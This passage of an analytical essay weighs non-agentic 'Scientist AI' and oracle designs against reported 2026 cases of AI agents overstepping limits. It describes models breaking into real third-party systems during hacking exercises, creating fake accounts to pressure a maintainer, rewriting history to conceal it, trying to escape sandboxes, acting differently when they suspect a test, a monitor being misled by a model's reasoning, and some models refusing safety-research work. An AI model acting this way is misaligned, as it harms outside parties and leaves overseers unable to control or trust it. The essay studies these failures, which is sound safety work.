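Karnofsky had already written the idea as a short program for Jaan Tallinn in 2011. It goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Tallinn thought the step "predict the outcome" hid too much of the difficulty, and asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into something more general. Changing the last instruction from "report" to "execute" would make it an agent. Yudkowsky replied that a route has one obvious measure, travel time, whereas a plan that changes the world has more consequences than anyone could read. To report the right ones, the tool would have to know what people care about, and getting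 an AI to know that is a large part of alignment.

Arbital's entry *relevant limited AI* poses the open problem of describing an AI whose limits make it much safer but that can still do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. Its example is an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) that can only write formal proofs of theorems people give it. A simple checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof. People learn one trustworthy fact, and the oracle has almost no way to influence them.

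Nobody has a plan for saving the world with a list of provable theorems. In MIRI's research, the hard part was mostly thinking of theorems worth proving. An oracle that suggested theorems about how to design an AI would be more useful, but it could then influence what people built. Supporters of proof oracles used to suggest asking about the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, but this did not end the acute risk period. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to show that such a machine would be of some help, but expects only two or three of the uses to be practical in time. Building only proof oracles wouldn't work either, because other developers would still build other kinds of AI.

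### Theories and probabilities

Bengio and colleagues propose a much less limited system, Scientist AI, which could answer questions about anything, including people and other AIs. It would be as intelligent as a dangerous agent but have no goals and very little freedom to act.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. The world model doesn't settle on one theory. It gives each a weight:

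weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose two theories explain how a drug slows a disease. Theory A takes 100 bits to write down and theory B takes 102, so A starts out four times as likely as B. If the trial results are eight times as probable under B, B ends up twice as likely as A, with a weight of two thirds. A new patient has a 90% chance of benefiting under A and a 30% chance under B. The inference machine outputs the weighted average, ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 30% = 50%.

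An ordinary neural network might learn only theory B and answer 30%. The difference matters most for questions about safety. If two theories fit the data equally well and one predicts that an action will be lethal, a cautious adviser should mention the danger, whichever theory it found first.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these averages. Bengio and colleagues plan to train one network to sample theories in proportion to their weights, and another to practise answering questions on invented cases that the theories generate. More computing power should bring the answers closer to a single correct value. Researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in narrow fields, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to show how to scale the methods up.

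The system would also learn from text differently from a language model, which learns what people are likely to write. If a flat-earth website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, Scientist AI would record only that the website made this claim. It would assess separately whether the claim is true, by looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence.

### Measures against hidden goals

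An oracle trained only to be accurate can still develop an incentive to interfere with the world. For example, if its training rewarded accuracy over the long run, it could score higher by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would therefore be trained on a fixed set of data, so that what happened after people read its answers would never affect its score.

Several other measures support this one. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. The system would refuse contradictory questions, because any answer would be as good as any other. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not follow a plan from one to the next. Users could also ask what would happen if somebody deleted the answer before anyone read it. Finally, theories that contain hidden instructions are longer, and even ten extra bits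 make a theory 1,024 times less likely.

That last measure applies to the theories, but a goal could also arise in the neural network that approximates them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this possibility. They call the part that gives probabilities the Predictor, and keep it separate from the Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to ask and what to release. They prove that, at every stage of training:

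chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly chosen ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Before the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If it had a 1% chance of making each error and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

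The example is less reassuring than it looks, because a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate one kind of harm, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and Richardson's theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but could not prove that it is right. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that somebody builds around the Predictor. It makes clear what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but most of the work of showing that it is true remains to be done.

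### Three uses, and what LawZero has built

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists explain their data and choose experiments. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocking the action if the probability was too high. It could also help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. An untrustworthy agent asked to help with that research might insert a back door into the code.

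Developers could build the guardrail first, since they could make a rough version by retraining an existing language model. For stronger assurance, they would train the full system from scratch so that it never learned to imitate people.

Bengio founded LawZero to build Scientist AI. The non-profit began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of the system at scale.

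By late 2026 LawZero had published designs and the formal safety argument, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experiment on its research page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the new design. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these kinds of disturbance during training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is in training.

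### Asking how to cure a disease

Suppose researchers want to cure a form of dementia. The inference machine can only evaluate answers that somebody supplies, so they can't ask it for a cure. They might instead give it patient records and laboratory results, and ask whether a certain drug would stop the disease in at least half of patients within two years. The world model generates theories of what is killing the brain cells, and the inference machine averages their predictions about the drug and outputs a probability, say 4%.

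So far the system has searched for theories that fit existing data, but it hasn't compared outcomes to choose one to bring about. It also hasn't found a cure, because someone still has to think of the right drug.

The system begins to search over outcomes when people want it to find the candidates for them. A short program could generate a million molecules, ask the inference machine the same question about each, and print those with the highest probabilities. This is Karnofsky's tool, with the inference machine making the predictions. The program ranks molecules only on the question as written, so a drug with terrible side effects could come first if nobody asked about side effects. The machine's mistakes will also rise to the top. If none of the molecules works but the machine wrongly gives one in 100,000 a high score, about ten useless drugs will head the list. Clinical trials would catch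 them, but a plan that people could try only once could not be tested this way.

The inference machine may also end up searching for plans itself. Researchers could ask it to assume that somebody had cured the disease by 2030, and to infer what that person probably did. To answer well, it would have to plan, by working out which actions lead to a cure. Suppose people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the cure by then and an unaligned AI has a 4 in 1,000 chance. In 80% of the futures with a cure, the AI found it, so the answer will probably describe a plan made by an AI with the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues would have the machine refuse questions whose premise is too improbable, which helps but rules out many of the breakthroughs people most want to ask about. They acknowledge that requests for plans of action could bring back the risks of goal-seeking AI.

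Choosing experiments takes a more limited search. Suppose two theories of the disease are equally likely. If an experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, the result would provide 0.53 bits of information on average. If the figures were 60% and 40%, it would provide only 0.03 bits. The system would suggest informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, and people would run the experiments. Infecting healthy volunteers might be very informative, so a guardrail would have to screen the suggestions.

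Premise 3 therefore still applies to finding the cure. The design still searches over outcomes, but it can put much of that search in a short program that people can read, separate from the neural network that has most of the knowledge.

### Predicting agents without becoming one

To predict what a rival AI or a general will do, Scientist AI would have to understand their goals and work out their plans. Critics worry that this reproduces the agent inside the predictor. An AI that could always predict Stockfish's next move would have to find moves as good as Stockfish's, and anyone who played the predicted moves would win as often as Stockfish does.

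Proponents accept that the system would be able to plan in this sense, but deny that it would prefer any of the plans to succeed. A language model imitates people, so a prompt can lead it to write as someone desperate to avoid being shut down. Scientist AI would instead treat that person's words as evidence about the person. Bengio and colleagues expect that a hidden agent, if one formed, would either show up in the system's stated reasons or have to make many coordinated errors that training penalises. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words could escape this check.

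Even a predictor with no goals can influence events. If a trusted AI announced that a bank had a 95% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. If the AI announced a 1% chance instead, the bank might survive. Either forecast comes true once people hear it, so choosing a forecast means choosing what happens to the bank. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold makes this choice using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places the problem in the Scaffold, and proposes a tie-breaking method that leaves no discretion.

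### Loops, laboratories and competitors

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop. They propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that technical measures can't prevent misuse without laws and treaties.

Some of its supporters now plan for such loops. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a Scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The complete system is an agent, but its goal is in code that people can read, not hidden in a neural network, which is an advantage over current agents. People can still write the wrong goal, though, and the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such agents.

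A related objection is that a competitive scientist has to run experiments, use tools and adapt to what it learns. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold or a person can do this. The Predictor can use a database or a simulation to improve its current answer, and later training can include the results of experiments. It must never learn from rewards for what its answers cause, because the design exists to avoid that kind of training. Current coding agents get much of their skill from rewards for finishing tasks, so training without such rewards could make Scientist AI less capable.

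The British research funder ARIA is already experimenting with what it calls AI Scientists. Despite the similar name, their design is nearly the opposite of Bengio's proposal, because they act. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, and use the results to start again.

Competition pushes developers in ARIA's direction. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and most of that value would come from doing people's work rather than advising them. Countries also want military agents before their rivals have them. Developers who want to think well of themselves have a motive to play down the danger. Each company or country may expect to lose if it holds back alone, even if they would all be safer if everyone held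 back.

Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of this race. They hope that a safe source of many of the same benefits would make governments more willing to restrict agents. They also offer the guardrail to companies that won't give agents up. This is probably the easiest part of the proposal to get adopted, but it has drawbacks. If an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone has to deal with 100 false alarms a day. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero or its successors would have to keep up with the richest AI companies.

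### Which candidate tasks it could do

A working Scientist AI would help most where people need trustworthy judgement more than action. Treaty inspectors could ask how likely it is that a data centre is hiding a forbidden training run, and alignment researchers could ask whether a proposed AI would deceive its operators. Such a system might avoid Yudkowsky's objection that people must align the helper first, because its honesty would come from having no goals rather than from having the right ones. Governments might also take warnings about AI more seriously if they came from a system with nothing to gain.

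A system that does not act would be much less useful for melting the world's GPUs. Designing machines to do this would take the same kind of search as finding a drug, but on a far larger scale and with only one chance to get it right. People would have to build and release the machines themselves, relying on forecasts they couldn't check.

Scientist AI's answers would not stop a developer who ignored them. Bengio and colleagues say that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. In that case, Scientist AI would be a step towards the system that ends the acute risk period, unless governments used its advice to end the period themselves. If the design works, it is a good candidate for a transformative system that isn't dangerously agentic. It doesn't yet count against Yudkowsky's forecast about which systems will come first, because LawZero is still developing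 the design's components while companies are already selling agents.

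## How research-capable AI agents have behaved

Since companies already sell agents, researchers can test premise 4 on working systems. If Soares's argument is right, an AI good at getting past obstacles will treat the limits people set as further obstacles. Several models that can work alone for hours did roughly this in 2026. The rival explanation is that faulty training and badly built tests caused the behaviour, that the models had no lasting aims of their own, and that developers can reduce the problem.

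Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Testers switch off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions of these models have.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each one, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

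The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used access from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. To open the account it needed, it had first looked for money to pay for a phone number. Nobody had told it to acquire money, so this is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, although the model sought the money only for the exercise.

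Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and it downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into an outside system after concluding it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in replays of that moment it stopped only about 5% of the time.

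An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model carried on, broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had revised that view. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without being given the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to hide anything.

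Some of this conduct doesn't fit Soares's picture of a laser that redirects itself around whatever blocks it. An AI set on getting the flag at all costs would not have tried to quit eight times. Opus 4.7 was also easy to stop. It acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and did so only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

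### The British test and its replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in July. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

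This time the model tried to hide what it had done. The Record reported that after a member of the public identified the malicious code, the model rewrote the project's history, called the code an accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm.

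The set-up made this behaviour more likely. According to Cyber Daily, UK AISI acknowledged that a mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which "pushed" the models towards breaking the rules. The testers had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told not to manipulate people. But an AI doing real research will often meet problems with no permitted solution, so it is not safe enough if it behaves well only when its task is possible.

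*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and works from that. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once the summary contained about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements.

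They then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs, whereas information about harm had made no difference. This is somewhat encouraging for controlling such an agent with instructions, but an agent that ignores a ban in about one run in eight would be far too unreliable for a task where a single failure could be lethal.

The model's excuses were often poor, and it sometimes cited the 2026 date as a sign that the world around it was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, though they had little direct evidence about how Anthropic trained it.

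### Smaller breaches and a shelved model

Anthropic had argued in September that such conduct was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server it should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data it had no permission to use or hadn't paid for. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the conduct much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

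In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). So a model doesn't need great ability to overstep a limit, though a weak one can do less damage.

OpenAI found a similar problem before release. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Soares might expect a newer model to behave worse. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as we would expect if developers can find and fix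 these faults.

### Does overriding limits rise with ability?

If Soares is right, models should override limits more often as they get better at long tasks, unless developers do extra work to prevent it. Anthropic and UK AISI have each compared several models in simulated scenarios. Anthropic measured how often a model did something severely harmful in a security exercise with no permitted solution, and how often it tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Across 100 scenarios, UK AISI measured how often a model tried to deliver an attack on an uninvolved party.

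| Model | Severe harm (Anthropic) | Tried to leave sandbox (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver attack (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |
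| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

In the British scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the less capable GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. The models' reasons for not attacking may explain this pattern. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited practical difficulties, which a more capable model could overcome. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

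Among the newer Claude models, attacks didn't rise steadily with ability. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Attempts to leave the sandbox didn't rise steadily with ability either. Mythos 5.1 never tried, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, had the highest rate, at 70%.

However, the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. To use invented figures, suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in none when it does. If its suspicion rose from 2% to 95% of runs, its attack rate would fall from about 59% to 3%, though it would be no safer in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

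A different suspicion, that nobody real is involved, could make a model look worse than it is, because the model may then attack more readily. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. In Anthropic's security scenarios, models did severe harm only after describing at least the people involved as fake. They were right, since the scenarios were simulated, but Mythos 5 used the same excuse when acting against real people.

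Each model was also trained differently, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of ability from that of training. A better experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way, then give them tasks they could finish only by crossing a limit, with as few signs of a test as possible. If the larger models crossed the limit more often even when crossing it was equally easy for all of them, Soares's argument would gain support. If the rate didn't change with size, the choice of training would look more important. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has reported such an experiment.

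Anthropic has come closer to the reverse experiment, changing the training while keeping the starting point fixed. It continued training a midway version of Mythos 5 in two ways, one of which included more exercises in respecting limits. In one such exercise, the developers made the task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 2.8 after the extra exercises, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

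Anthropic had left these exercises out partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and doubts that they caused much laziness. If that is right, training can teach a model to respect limits without making it much less persistent. The evidence is limited, since biased reasoning is only one cause of overriding limits, and Anthropic had also changed how it rewarded the released model for asking questions.

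Training can also make a model more likely to override limits. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for rewards, and it carried out an attack in 38% of runs of another simulation. The eight ordinary models tested, including the normal Opus 4.8, never did. The difference came from training rather than greater ability, so ability alone doesn't determine whether a model will override limits.

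Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because Premise 4 is about what happens by default, and Anthropic had done less alignment training on Mythos 5 than it could have. The results count against the stronger claim that such training has little effect. But they come from models people can still test and retrain after a failure, and they don't show whether the same exercises would be enough for an AI able to end the acute risk period.

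### Whether the models have aims of their own

An AI with a lasting aim that nobody assigned would be more worrying than one that stubbornly pursued an assigned task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of such aims by testing whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused some of the work.

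In other tests, however, Anthropic found models disobeying a user in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Nobody had assigned these aims, so not all misbehavior by current models comes from pursuing a task too hard. But an aim that appears in one test may disappear when the test ends. The same unassigned goal turning up in many unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence of a lasting aim, especially if the model gave up success at those tasks to pursue it.

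### Safety that depends on weakness

Optimists are reassured that developers can learn from such failures. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, written before the summer's incidents, quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

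METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar judgement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This is largely passive safety, which premise 2 says an AI able to end the acute risk period can't have, and which will weaken as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

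METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and people can learn only from failures they notice. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of Mythos 5's break-in, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the system flagged about half of the actions.
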